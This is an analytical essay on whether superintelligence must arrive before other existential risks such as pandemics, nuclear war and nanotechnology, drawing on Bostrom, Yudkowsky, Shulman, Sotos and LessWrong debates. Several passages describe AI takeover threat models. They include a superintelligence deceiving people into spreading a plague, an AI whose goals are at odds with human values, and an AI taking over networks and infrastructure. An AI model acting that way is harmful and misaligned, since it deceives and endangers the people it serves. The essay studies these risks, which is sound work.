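# Must Superintelligence Come Before Other Existential Risks?

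## What the claim says and how it arose

Several technologies might one day be able to end human civilization. They usually include engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, superintelligence (artificial intelligence far more capable than its makers), and molecular nanotechnology, meaning hypothetical machines that build products with atomic precision and possibly copy themselves. People who study these dangers disagree about how they depend on one another, for example whether an engineered pandemic could end civilization before anyone had built a superintelligence.

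Some writers answer yes, or nearly yes. They think machine superintelligence is fairly easy to reach and expect the other dangerous technologies to arrive only after it. Others reply that people in a laboratory or an army can cause a catastrophe using human intelligence alone, perhaps decades before any superintelligence exists. A third group thinks AI will mainly speed up the other dangers, long before it becomes superintelligent. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because the phrase "superintelligence comes first" can mean several things.

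### The terms

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Narrow AI is software that exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a program that designs proteins better than any chemist but can do nothing else. If a narrow program helped someone cause a pandemic, AI would have contributed, but superintelligence would not have come first.

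An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reached a very similar definition by sorting dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each person. Existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity. A global catastrophe that humanity could recover from is "endurable". Bostrom classed as endurable a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

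In one version of the example pandemic the survivors rebuild, and in the other nobody does. People disagree about where the boundary lies. Bostrom worried that a collapsed society might find the easy coal, oil and ores already gone. Carl Shulman, who had spent years comparing these risks, was more hopeful in the discussion under *Against "AI risk"* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. He expected survivors to regain lost technology with high probability, because metal is more accessible in ruined cities than in the ground, and biomass and hydropower can replace some fossil fuel. Another participant answered that rivers suit hydropower only in some places and that biomass is a poor fuel for trains. Someone else objected to the definition itself, because calling an event non-existential is little comfort if 99% of humanity dies and the rest hunt and gather for a few millennia.

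Whether superintelligence is likely to come first can depend on whether we count only existential disasters or catastrophic ones too. Shulman judged an extinction-level biological event much less likely than a merely catastrophic one, but thought the two probabilities were similar for AI. Someone who agrees with him can expect a terrible pandemic before superintelligence and still doubt that an existential one will happen before then.

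### Order, need and inevitability

Precedence is only the claim that superintelligence arrives earlier than another dangerous technology. Strict necessity is the much stronger claim that the other danger cannot arise at all without superintelligence. Practical necessity is the claim that the danger could arise without superintelligence, but so slowly that superintelligence will in practice come first. Unavoidability is the claim that people will eventually build superintelligence, whatever they choose to do about it.

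A little notation helps. Let *S* be the date on which superintelligence arrives and *D* the date on which the other danger does, with "never" counting as infinity. Then:

- Precedence means that *S* < *D*.
- Strict necessity means that in every possible course of events, if *D* is finite, then *S* < *D*.
- Practical necessity needs one more quantity, *D*₀, the date on which the danger would arrive in a world that never built a superintelligence. It means that *D*₀ is finite but that *S* < *D*₀ is close to certain.

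Strict necessity implies precedence, because a prerequisite comes before whatever requires it. The pandemic therefore cannot come before superintelligence. But strict necessity does not guarantee that anyone will build a superintelligence, and if nobody does, the pandemic never happens either.

The fact that one thing came before another does not show that the second required the first. The telephone came before the aeroplane, but flight did not require telephones. If superintelligence arrives in one decade and a civilization-ending pathogen in the next, the order alone is no evidence that the pathogen depended on the superintelligence.

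The two kinds of necessity also fail in different ways. A single counterexample, even a hypothetical one, refutes strict necessity as long as people with ordinary tools could feasibly bring about the danger. Nuclear weapons are a candidate counterexample to the sweeping version, on which every existential risk requires superintelligence. Bostrom dated the first man-made existential risk to the first atomic explosion, when there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, and he saw a much greater one in the American and Soviet arsenals that followed. Neither involved superintelligence. A defender of the sweeping version can reply that even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors, and Shulman reported that experts on nuclear winter had told him much the same. But Bostrom counts a war as an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure that humanity would come through it.

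A counterexample of this kind does not refute practical necessity. If, to use invented numbers, unaided laboratories would need eighty years to develop a civilization-ending pathogen and superintelligence were thirty years away, strict necessity would be false because a route without superintelligence exists, but superintelligence would still come first by fifty years. A critic of practical necessity therefore has to argue about speed, and show either that the eighty-year estimate is too high or that the thirty-year estimate is too low. Both estimates are also wide ranges. If the pathogen might take only twenty years, superintelligence is likely to come first rather than nearly certain to, which is too weak to support the claim that it must come first in practice.

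Whether superintelligence must come first depends on the danger in question. Practical necessity could hold for molecular nanotechnology and fail for pandemics, and nuclear weapons already came first, in 1945. The arrival of a technology is also different from the catastrophe it makes possible. A dangerous technology can arrive before superintelligence while its catastrophe comes later or never happens. Nuclear arsenals, for example, have existed for decades without ending civilization.

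The claim that superintelligence is unavoidable, if stated carefully, is separate from the claim that it must come before other existential risks. Bostrom wrote that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", and he doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Yet the same paper lists ways in which progress might stop for good, including a stable and repressive world government, exhausted resources, and the difficulty of the next steps. An engineered pandemic, which people might choose to release, would stop it too. Read literally, then, unavoidability implies that nothing can end technological civilization before superintelligence arrives, which assumes without argument that superintelligence comes before any civilization-ending event. The defensible version is that superintelligence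 will arrive if civilization lasts long enough, and this has no bearing on the order.

### Two meanings of "simple"

Arguments that superintelligence must come first often rely on the idea that it is simple. This can mean either that few technical breakthroughs stand between present machines and a superintelligence, or that the forecast depends on few uncertain premises. These claims are easy to confuse, but showing that one is true does not establish the other.

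A 2010 exchange on LessWrong illustrates the technical meaning. It appeared in the comments on Alexander Kruel's *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). The SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that worked on the safety of advanced AI. One commenter contrasted two ways general AI might come about. In the first, a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project works through a long series of hard problems. In the second, a few people in a basement stumble on the last missing insight, much as the Wright brothers did at Kitty Hawk. Superintelligence is simple in the second case in the sense that few breakthroughs remain. Another commenter doubted the analogy because first prototypes usually accomplish little and need a great deal of later work.

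Even if the basement picture is right, the forecast that superintelligence will precede every other danger depends on five premises. The missing insight must exist, and somebody must find it soon. The resulting machine must be able to improve itself, or its successors, in an accelerating feedback loop, known as an intelligence explosion. A lack of hardware or experimental data must not stall the loop. And rival technologies must develop slowly in the meantime. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a forecast can be shaky even when the technical path is short. A long bridge, by contrast, takes thousands of engineering steps, yet the prediction that it will open depends on little more than money and time.

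### From nanotechnology to AI

Around the year 2000, nanotechnology worried some futurists more than AI did. In a paper he first drafted in 2001, Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we live in, a badly programmed superintelligence, and a genetically engineered pathogen. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and didn't claim it was precise. He had views about the safest order of arrival, but he listed the probability that superintelligence would come before advanced nanotechnology among the things forecasters still had to estimate.

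The question became a public quarrel in August 2010. The Singularity Institute was asking for donations to support research on "friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people, and Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked why this cause deserved the money. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he complained that the institute's estimates relied on one another, with very little outside evidence. He also said that educated people he knew saw too many open questions to justify neglecting nearer dangers that might also wipe humanity out. One donor answered that he saw nuclear, biological, nanotechnological and AI threats as all under development at once, in a race to become real, and that he hoped friendly AI would win it. He was treating friendly AI's early arrival as a goal to work for, rather than as a law of technological development.

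Two months later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) reconstructed the institute's reasoning in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. In his reconstruction, if someone builds an advanced general AI without a design that provably keeps it friendly, it will probably improve itself very quickly, and the resulting superhuman system will probably have an architecture at odds with human values. Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he did not accept the premises. In a post on 1 November 2010, Kruel asked the institute to publish its probabilities and to show how the risk from AI outweighs other existential risks. He also asked whether superhuman intelligence would be a serious danger at all in a world without advanced nanotechnology. Goertzel replied in the comments that a formal version of the argument would probably support neither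 confident alarm nor complacency. Another reader wrote that superhuman AI is possible but "not inevitable".

By November 2011 Kruel had reversed the supposed dependence. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* he argued that an AI without nanotechnology would have to buy its chips from existing factories and rely on people for much of its work, so any explosion would be slow. If AI developed gradually, humanity would have to face the other risks in the meantime. A reader replying in the thread *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* identified the real disagreement, observing that Kruel seemed to object more to AI's place among the risks than to the idea that AI is a risk.

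The same is true of *Against "AI risk"*, which asked why the institute and the forum worried so much about runaway AI and so little, apparently, about biological and nanotechnological disaster or a highly destructive war. Shulman replied that he thought biological risk was a smaller threat to humanity's whole future than AI risk, and much better funded. The nanotechnology literature had not impressed him, and he found it hard to see how a war could destroy all life without help from AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology. None of these arguments requires AI to arrive first. A person can rank AI above pandemics because an AI catastrophe is more likely to be permanent, or because preparing for it takes longer, and still expect a pandemic sooner. The disputes of 2010 to 2012 were mostly about how to rank the risks, which does not settle the order in which they will arrive.

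As AI advanced, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) again challenged the priority of superintelligence, this time by pointing to other catastrophes that do not require it. The FAQ of the website *Existential Risk* lists advanced synthetic biology, nanotechnological weapons and machine superintelligence side by side as dangers that this century might produce. More recent writing on the intelligence explosion tends to treat AI more as a source of other risks than as one risk among many, because a burst of automated research could produce new hazards in quick succession, along with the risk that whoever controls the most capable systems seizes power.

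The dispute now has three main positions, and they differ on more than the order of arrival.

| Claim | Superintelligence comes first | Superintelligence is not needed | AI speeds up the other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | Yes, for most or all dangers that do not exist yet | Not assured: a pandemic or a war could come first | Open: progress in AI also brings the rival dangers closer |
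| Strict necessity | Sometimes implied, though the position can do without it | No | No |
| Practical necessity | Yes; this is the position's firmest ground | No, at least for biological and nuclear dangers | Only in part: some dangers may be slow without AI, but AI short of superintelligence may suffice |
| Unavoidability | Usually yes | Open | Open |
| Simplicity | Yes, in the sense that few breakthroughs remain | Doubtful, because the forecast needs many uncertain premises | Not required in either sense |

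## The case that superintelligence comes first

Four arguments support the view that superintelligence will arrive before the other dangers. Different people developed them over about twenty-five years, usually while deciding what to work on, asking for donations or warning the public, and few set out to prove which danger would come first.

### Intelligence as the source of technology

Every technology is a product of intelligence, and small differences in intelligence seem to have large technological effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, compared humans with chimpanzees in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, and only humans build skyscrapers. If such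 a small step in brain size led to cities, a machine that exceeded humans by a similar step could bring equally large changes in every field at once.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that superintelligence might be the last invention humans ever need to make, because it would do research better than any person and possibly better than everyone together. He thought the first superintelligence would probably be quick to develop any foreseeable technology, including mature molecular manufacturing and weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, similarly includes bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the hazards of an intelligence explosion.

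If all this is right, the other dangerous technologies will arrive soon after superintelligence at the latest, but some could still arrive before it. In the earlier notation, where *S* is the date of superintelligence and *D* the date of the other danger, the argument establishes that *D* is no later than shortly after *S*. It doesn't establish that *D* falls after *S*, which is what it would mean for superintelligence to come first.

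Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes the scientific community, which he considered too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect and worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation. Yet the scientific community produced nuclear weapons. Every dangerous technology requires intelligence, but at least one required only human intelligence, organized in large groups.

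A defender can make the weaker claim that superintelligence is necessary in practice because human researchers would be too slow. Whether they would be depends on how difficult the remaining work is. Superintelligence would be strictly necessary only if some danger were beyond what human researchers could create, however long they worked. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky claimed this about nanotechnology, and both feared that people might develop it and use it in war.

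Yudkowsky thought that the intelligence needed to cause a disaster was falling. In his half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He had AI in mind, since more powerful computers let people build it with less understanding, but the same reasoning applies to any danger whose tools keep improving. It counts against the idea that ordinary researchers will need a very long time to create such a danger.

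### Software against laboratory work

AI researchers can also test ideas faster than researchers in biotechnology or nanotechnology because so much of AI is software. A programmer can change some code, run it and often see the result the same day. A biologist has to wait for organisms to grow, and an engineer who wants to build with single atoms must first build the instruments.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suspected that AI is mainly a software problem, and added that by the time somebody writes the right program, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. Bostrom had already pointed out that, apart from the hardware, an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing. A second laboratory needs its own building, equipment and trained staff. Speed would multiply the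 advantage, since a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week.

A simple model shows how much faster testing could matter. If a technology needs *n* consecutive rounds of trial and error and each takes time *t*, development takes *n* × *t*. If each round takes an hour in software and a week (168 hours) in a laboratory, software development is 168 times faster for the same *n*. The advantage disappears if superintelligence needs 168 times as many rounds, and nobody knows *n* for either technology. Fast testing also helps less if progress depends on a new idea. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues thought that AI would require "new insight", which a quick test may not produce even if it can check it.

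Much of the argument describes an AI that already exists. Nobody can copy the first superintelligence until somebody has built it, so easy copying explains why progress would be fast after *S* but does little to make *S* arrive sooner. Yudkowsky drew this distinction for another purpose, in reply to critics who argued that a self-improving AI would be slow because AI research was slow. He said they might as well confuse the speed of physics research with the speed of nuclear reactions. Physicists took years to build the first reactor, but once it was running, events inside it happened far faster than anyone could think. By the same reasoning, the speed of a finished AI is no evidence that people will finish it soon.

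Forecasts of AI progress have been too optimistic before. In 1955 the founders of AI research expected ten men to make significant progress on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement in a two-month summer project. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues cited that misjudgment in 2010 and admitted that they could not be confident of human-level AI within a few decades. AI has advanced rapidly since then, which makes the software argument stronger. But the leading systems now depend on specialized chips and enormous data centres, so AI also faces physical delays.

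This argument therefore makes it more likely that superintelligence comes first, and it could establish practical necessity for a technology that still needs many slow physical experiments. Molecular nanotechnology is the best candidate, because nobody has yet built its basic machines. The argument is weaker for pathogens, which already exist in nature, and irrelevant to nuclear weapons. It doesn't support strict necessity, because even slow experiments eventually end.

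### Money and talent

The third argument is based on spending. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes in the entry *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* that a significant share of the world's economy now goes into making AI more capable. Investors do not spend tens of billions of dollars on creating superviruses, and supervirus engineers do not earn the millions, or occasionally hundreds of millions, that some AI researchers do. The world invests in nuclear power, but private companies aren't racing to build larger nuclear weapons.

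The supplement also explains why the spending is likely to continue. Each improvement in AI yields more wealth and power, until AI passes some unknown threshold and kills everyone. The supplement compares this to an imaginary world in which nuclear power plants become more profitable as their uranium becomes more enriched, but ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment. In that world, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and each would rather take part than watch. This is the most persuasive part of the investment argument, because a company can sell a moderately capable AI and use the revenue to build a better one, whereas it couldn't fund a supervirus by selling a half-finished version.

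However, spending is a poor measure of how soon a technology will arrive unless we also know how much it costs to develop. In an invented example, superintelligence needs another $2 trillion of work and receives $200 billion a year, while a civilization-ending weapon needs $500 million and receives $50 million a year. AI receives 4,000 times as much money, but both projects take ten years. AI's larger budget suggests that superintelligence will come first only if the other dangers are not far cheaper to develop, and people who worry about pandemics often do so because they think a pathogen might be cheap.

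A more basic objection is that heavy investment can explain why one technology arrives before another, but it can't make the later one depend on the earlier one. The supplement itself supports this objection when it says that the risk of nuclear war would be much greater if companies were competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the ranking of the dangers depends partly on where people put their money.

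The supplement concedes the point about need. It calls nuclear war and bioterrorism real threats, says the world is "big and troubled enough for all three", and denies that anyone should ignore the other issues. It claims only that superintelligence is uniquely pressing, because corporations are rushing to build it and might succeed within a few years, though nobody knows how long they will take. This position is consistent, but it is a claim about urgency, not strict necessity. It supports precedence, and also practical necessity if the spending gap lasts and the rival risks are expensive to address.

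### Comparing the risks

Some of the people who expected AI to matter most had first examined the alternatives. Shulman, who judged biological risk to be smaller and better funded than AI risk, had also looked into nuclear winter, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate risks, geoengineering and robotic weapons without minds of their own. None seemed to him both as large and as neglected as AI. He was speaking only for himself, but he said in the thread *Against "AI risk"* that his conversations with experts and a survey of experts supported his view of biological risk.

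One of his reasons was that humanity can learn from small biological disasters, since an outbreak that kills some people mobilizes governments against a worse one. This is a good reason to think disease is less likely to cause extinction, but it assumes that lesser biological disasters will come early, so it hardly supports the view that AI comes before them. Shulman also reported that Bill Gates considered AI the larger existential risk but preferred to work on biology. According to Shulman, Gates thought biological catastrophe was the larger danger in the medium term and easier to do something about.

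The comparison also depends on what counts as AI. Shulman included brain emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains, and much of what might go wrong in a world full of them. Another participant objected that most readers take "AI risk" to mean something narrower. A broader definition counts more risks as AI risks but does not make any particular machine arrive earlier.

One argument that AI poses a much larger existential risk than biology does not depend on dates. Its premises are that nearly all the existential risk from biology comes from deliberate attacks, because an accident would be very unlikely to kill everyone; that a deliberate AI catastrophe is at least as likely as a deliberate biological one; and that more than 90% of the existential risk from AI comes from accidents. Deliberate misuse would then make up less than a tenth of AI risk but still be at least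 about as large as all biological risk, so AI risk would be roughly ten times biological risk or more. All three premises are open to dispute, especially the second, and even if they are true, the biological danger could arrive decades before superintelligence.

People also made these comparisons to decide where to give money. *Other Existential Risks*, a 2010 LessWrong post, examined the Singularity Institute's case for priority, which it interpreted as the claim that, at the margin, an organization with the institute's resources could best prevent an existential catastrophe by promoting friendly AI and opposing unsafe AI. "At the margin" refers to the effect of the next donation. Even if biology were the more imminent danger, that donation could do less good there if larger funders had already paid for the most useful work.

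The ranking still bears on order through the hazard rate, the probability per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is *h* and superintelligence is *T* years away, the chance that the event happens first is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. For illustration, if superintelligence were thirty years away, a civilization-ending pandemic with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year would have about a 3% chance of coming first. A terrible but survivable pandemic with a rate of 1% a year would have about a 26% chance. Shulman's distinction between existential and merely catastrophic biological events can therefore matter a lot for the order.

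This version supports the claim that superintelligence would come before an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the pathogen would arrive late, since someone might create it and never release it. There is also little evidence either way on whether the hazard rate is low. In the comments on *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a 2025 thread about AI and biological risk, David Thorstad wrote that there is not much evidence for existential risk from biological causes. Another participant noted that the figures under discussion already allowed for a short wait until superintelligence. Such figures aren't independent evidence that superintelligence comes first, since they are lower partly because the forecaster expects it to arrive soon.

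### A race that AI could lose

None of the four arguments makes the order certain, and the early writers who cared most about it thought AI might well come second. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a March post to a transhumanist mailing list, den Otter (1999) quoted Yudkowsky's forecast at the time. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans was 2020, and he expected war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015, at least five years earlier. His most optimistic date for AI was 2006, but his earliest date for the war was 2003. On this forecast, AI would come first only if it arrived unusually early or nanotechnology arrived late.

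In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore proposed building AI quickly. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005. The 2010 date was his guess at the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, and he said it was not the most likely date.

The plan includes a section on what to do if nanotechnology came first. He wanted some people to survive in space stations, out of the line of fire, and he wanted programmers to design an AI in advance that could run on the far more powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. He thought somebody would create superhuman intelligence sooner or later, as long as intelligent life survived in the Solar System.

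The clearest statement dates from January 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Paradox*, was answering John Marlow, who favoured developing nanotechnology in spite of its dangers and opposed building an AI brighter than people. Yudkowsky replied that he could not see any way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war. Weapons had been stronger than defences since the first intercontinental missiles, and nanotechnology would widen the gap while removing the conditions that had so far prevented nuclear war. He then wrote down humanity's chance of survival as a product:

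P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it friendly)

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented values of 50%, 80% and 50%, the chance of survival is 20%. If AI had to come first, the first factor would be 1 and could be left out, and the chance of survival would be 40%. Yudkowsky included that factor because he thought AI might not come first.

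Yudkowsky's formula also treats the chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first as zero. Suppose instead that nanotechnology has a 50% chance of coming first, and that humanity would then have a 30% chance of getting through it before facing AI with the same 40% chance as before. That adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6%, and raises total survival from 20% to 26%. The case for hurrying weakens as that 30% rises. It weakens further if haste makes the first group less likely to build a friendly AI, because a gain in the first factor then causes a loss in the third.

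The dates passed without a nanotechnological war or a superintelligence. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that in 2000 the Singularity Institute expected to reach transhuman AI by 2020 at the latest, and probably around 2008 or 2010. ("Grey goo" means self-replicating machines that run out of control.) Since both technologies took longer than Yudkowsky feared or hoped, the failed forecasts are little evidence of which is closer. They do show how unreliable an estimate of P(AI comes first) can be, even from someone who had thought about the question for years.

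Bostrom's 2003 paper also leaves the order open. He wrote that if superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the risk from nanotechnology and many others, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive the risks from both. He concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though "with great care". Advice to hurry would make little sense if the order were already fixed.

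### Order in the 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky returned to the question of whether AI or nanotechnology should come first in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he had drafted by August 2006. He called it "something of a trick question", because the answer depends on whether success with one would help with the other, and has little to do with how dangerous or difficult either technology is on its own. A friendly AI could help people deal with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would supply enormous computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. He therefore said that, other things being equal, he would "greatly prefer" friendly AI to come first.

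The same reasoning applies to biology. If a technology carries a catastrophic risk and makes AI neither easier nor harder, Yudkowsky would still rather face AI first, because a friendly AI should help with nearly any later problem. He doubted that people could count on building defences before weapons, since weapons are usually simpler. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox in war before anyone had a vaccine.

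In 2001 he had also said that AI was much less risky than nanotechnology, and that he thought he knew how to build a friendly AI. The later argument is stronger because it depends on neither claim. But it is about which order would be better, and preferring one order is not evidence that events will happen that way.

The chapter's one real argument about which technology will come first is about a different rival to AI: scanning human brains into computers and making the copies smarter. Yudkowsky thought it implausible that this would happen before anyone built an AI, as some people hoped. Running a scanned brain takes more computing power than the brain itself has, and improving it safely requires a detailed understanding of how it works. Researchers would have enough computing power, and probably enough brain science, to build an AI long before they could do all of that. He compared the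 plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aircraft from scratch would be easier.

A claim of practical necessity needs this kind of argument, which identifies what the rival technology requires and shows that AI requires less of the same things. No similar argument works for engineered pathogens, because people can create them without the computing power or the brain science that would suffice for superintelligence. For nanotechnology, the dependence may run the other way. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to be the most likely source of brain scanners good enough for the job, and thought it would also make AI easier to build.

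Yudkowsky also thought nanotechnology was dangerous without a superintelligence. According to Shulman, he often named it as the existential risk he would work on if he learned that AI was impossible.

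## The case that other catastrophes need no superintelligence

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a danger that people created without superintelligence. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that nine states had about 12,187 of them at the start of 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

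Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so superintelligence was neither strictly nor practically necessary for them. The remaining objection is that humanity would recover from a nuclear war, so no existential danger has yet appeared without superintelligence.

In a nuclear war, the warheads would fall mostly on the countries fighting, and the main danger to everyone else would be smoke. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes fires covering thousands or tens of thousands of square miles and sending tens of millions of tons of soot into the air. The resulting famine would kill most people and large animals, in an extinction event like the one that killed the dinosaurs. But the experts whose views Carl Shulman relayed in *Against "AI risk"* thought an existential disaster very unlikely even after a global nuclear war.

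These two views are closer than they look. A famine that killed 95% of eight billion people would kill "most people" and still leave 400 million alive. The outcome would then depend on whether the survivors could rebuild. A war might also do permanent damage indirectly, by leaving survivors without hospitals or vaccine factories when the next pandemic came.

Even a 1% chance that an all-out war would permanently end technological civilization would refute the sweeping version of strict necessity, and nobody has shown that the chance is zero. But a 1% chance is poor support for a forecast that nuclear war will end civilization before superintelligence arrives.

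### "Dumb risks"

In the 2010 LessWrong debates about the Singularity Institute, one critic argued that "many dumb risks" could wipe out humanity without any superhuman intelligence, and that people vastly overestimated the power of intelligence. Without advanced nanotechnology, the critic argued, an AI might have to settle for taking over computer networks and infrastructure. A large solar storm could do similar damage, so on this view preventing an AI disaster was no longer a far higher funding priority than preventing other disasters.

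Defenders of the institute answered that hacking, biological warfare and nanotechnological warfare are all arms races, in which greater intelligence gives a decisive edge. They said an army from 2000 would easily crush one from 1800, even though its soldiers would be no cleverer. They also objected to judging AI by a list of known weapons, since a chimpanzee who listed every way it could imagine a human attacking would leave out the ways that mattered. The critic replied that appealing to powers nobody has thought of could make invading aliens sound just as frightening. A defender responded that progress in computing and neuroscience gives some reason to expect AI, while nobody has a comparable reason to expect aliens soon.

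One defender granted that dumb risks could also wipe out humanity, but claimed that only a superhuman intelligence with different desires was "guaranteed" to do it. The defender thereby gave up the claim that superintelligence is strictly necessary, and was left claiming only that it is the worst danger. "Guaranteed" is also much stronger than anything the defenders had argued for. Another participant said that few people were pursuing the dumb risks, which is relevant to timing. But a danger can advance without anyone intending it, as when biologists improve their tools in order to cure diseases.

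The critic's own examples had a different weakness, which was that they could fall short of existential catastrophe. A solar storm, for instance, could wreck power grids and still leave nearly everyone alive. Showing that an existential catastrophe needs no superintelligence required identifying which other risks could go that far and how likely they were.

### Minds and the means they act through

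John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, made a more systematic attempt in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. He began by separating "central systems", which make decisions, from the "peripheral systems" through which they change the world. A head of government is part of a central system, while a nuclear arsenal or a water network is a peripheral system. He also counted speech and writing as peripheral, because words can start a war.

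A mind can't hurt anyone without a peripheral system to act through. Sotos compared such a mind to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who can think but can barely move or speak. A peripheral system can be deadly even with no mind behind it, as the dinosaurs' asteroid was. A mediocre mind with powerful means is also deadly. Stalin's state security apparatus killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938, and Sotos remarked that Stalin, with the same brain, could not have done this in Switzerland. Even small-brained animals can prevail over large-brained ones. Snakes bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them.

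Sotos concluded that the existential danger lies in the peripheral systems. The Stalin example supports the weaker claim that great harm required both the man and the apparatus. Stalin also had to gain control of the security services, which he did over many years by outmanoeuvring rivals. People who fear superintelligence worry that a machine would be much better at this than he was.

Sotos claimed that for any given peripheral system, people assisted by narrow AI can pose the same threat as a superintelligence, or a similar one, and can pose it earlier. He called narrow AI a "savant", a term that covered both a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold. His main example was Bostrom's scenario in which a superintelligence tricks people into helping it try to destroy humanity with a plague. Sotos found the scenario coherent but thought it misguided to worry about it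 today, because malicious people with good software and willing colleagues could attempt the same thing sooner.

He then sorted the dangers by the least capable mind that could cause them. Meteors and supervolcanoes need no mind, and the social causes of past dark ages needed only people. People with today's software could cause nuclear war, engineered plagues, climate change and the failure of internet-dependent services. He assigned self-replicating nanotechnology and killer robots to people with future software, which left only "new inventions" for a superintelligence.

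However, Sotos explicitly assumed that people could build the nanotechnology and the robots without a superintelligence, so his chart isn't evidence against anyone who thinks nanotechnology is too hard for human researchers. "New inventions" are also an exception to his rule, because no earlier human threat would resemble a weapon that only a superintelligence could invent. Sotos answered that a superintelligence would not need new weapons if people had left the old ones unsecured. That is reasonable, but he also wanted people to secure the old ones, and if they did, new inventions would become the main concern.

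Two actors with the same means can also have different chances of success, like a novice and a grandmaster with identical chess pieces. People with narrow software might try to cause a catastrophe years before superintelligence exists but fail because they plan badly or the police catch them.

Sotos's practical advice is still fairly sound despite these objections. He wanted governments to limit what anyone in control of dangerous systems could do with them, as the United States has tried to do with safeguards against unauthorized nuclear launches. Such limits might help even against a superintelligence. If its plan required large quantities of some physical product, it would have to wait while factories made enough, and people could use that time to stop it.

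### The ceiling effect

Sotos also argued that a superintelligence can add little danger to a world that is already very dangerous, because no probability can exceed 100%. If 3,000 biologists without moral restraint had a 99% chance of ending civilization in the next twenty years, a murderous superintelligence could raise that risk by at most one percentage point.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the 99% figure, which corresponds to a risk of about 21% a year. Elsewhere in the essay, Sotos supposed that each of 3,000 biologists has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization in a given year. Together they would have about a 6% chance of doing so in twenty years, so a superintelligence could add up to 94 percentage points to the risk.

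The same reasoning works in reverse. If superintelligence arrived first and was nearly certain to end civilization, biotechnology could add almost no risk. So Sotos cannot use the ceiling effect to show that human-made dangers come first; he needs independent grounds. He even suggested that breakthroughs in computer science might reduce the threat from superintelligence if they made biological software more dangerous. That would leave less risk for a superintelligence to add, but it would not make anyone safer.

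The ceiling effect also gives only limited guidance about what to work on. Suppose humanity has independent 50% chances of surviving its self-made dangers and of surviving superintelligence. It then has a 25% chance of surviving both, and removing either danger raises that to 50%. Progress against pandemics therefore makes work on superintelligence more valuable. The ceiling effect justifies neglecting superintelligence only if the risk from self-made dangers is very high and will stay high.

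### A formula for the lifetime of a civilization

To put numbers on the argument, Sotos used a formula from an earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017). That paper examined how long civilizations last once many of their members can destroy them, and whether this might explain why astronomers have found no others in the galaxy.

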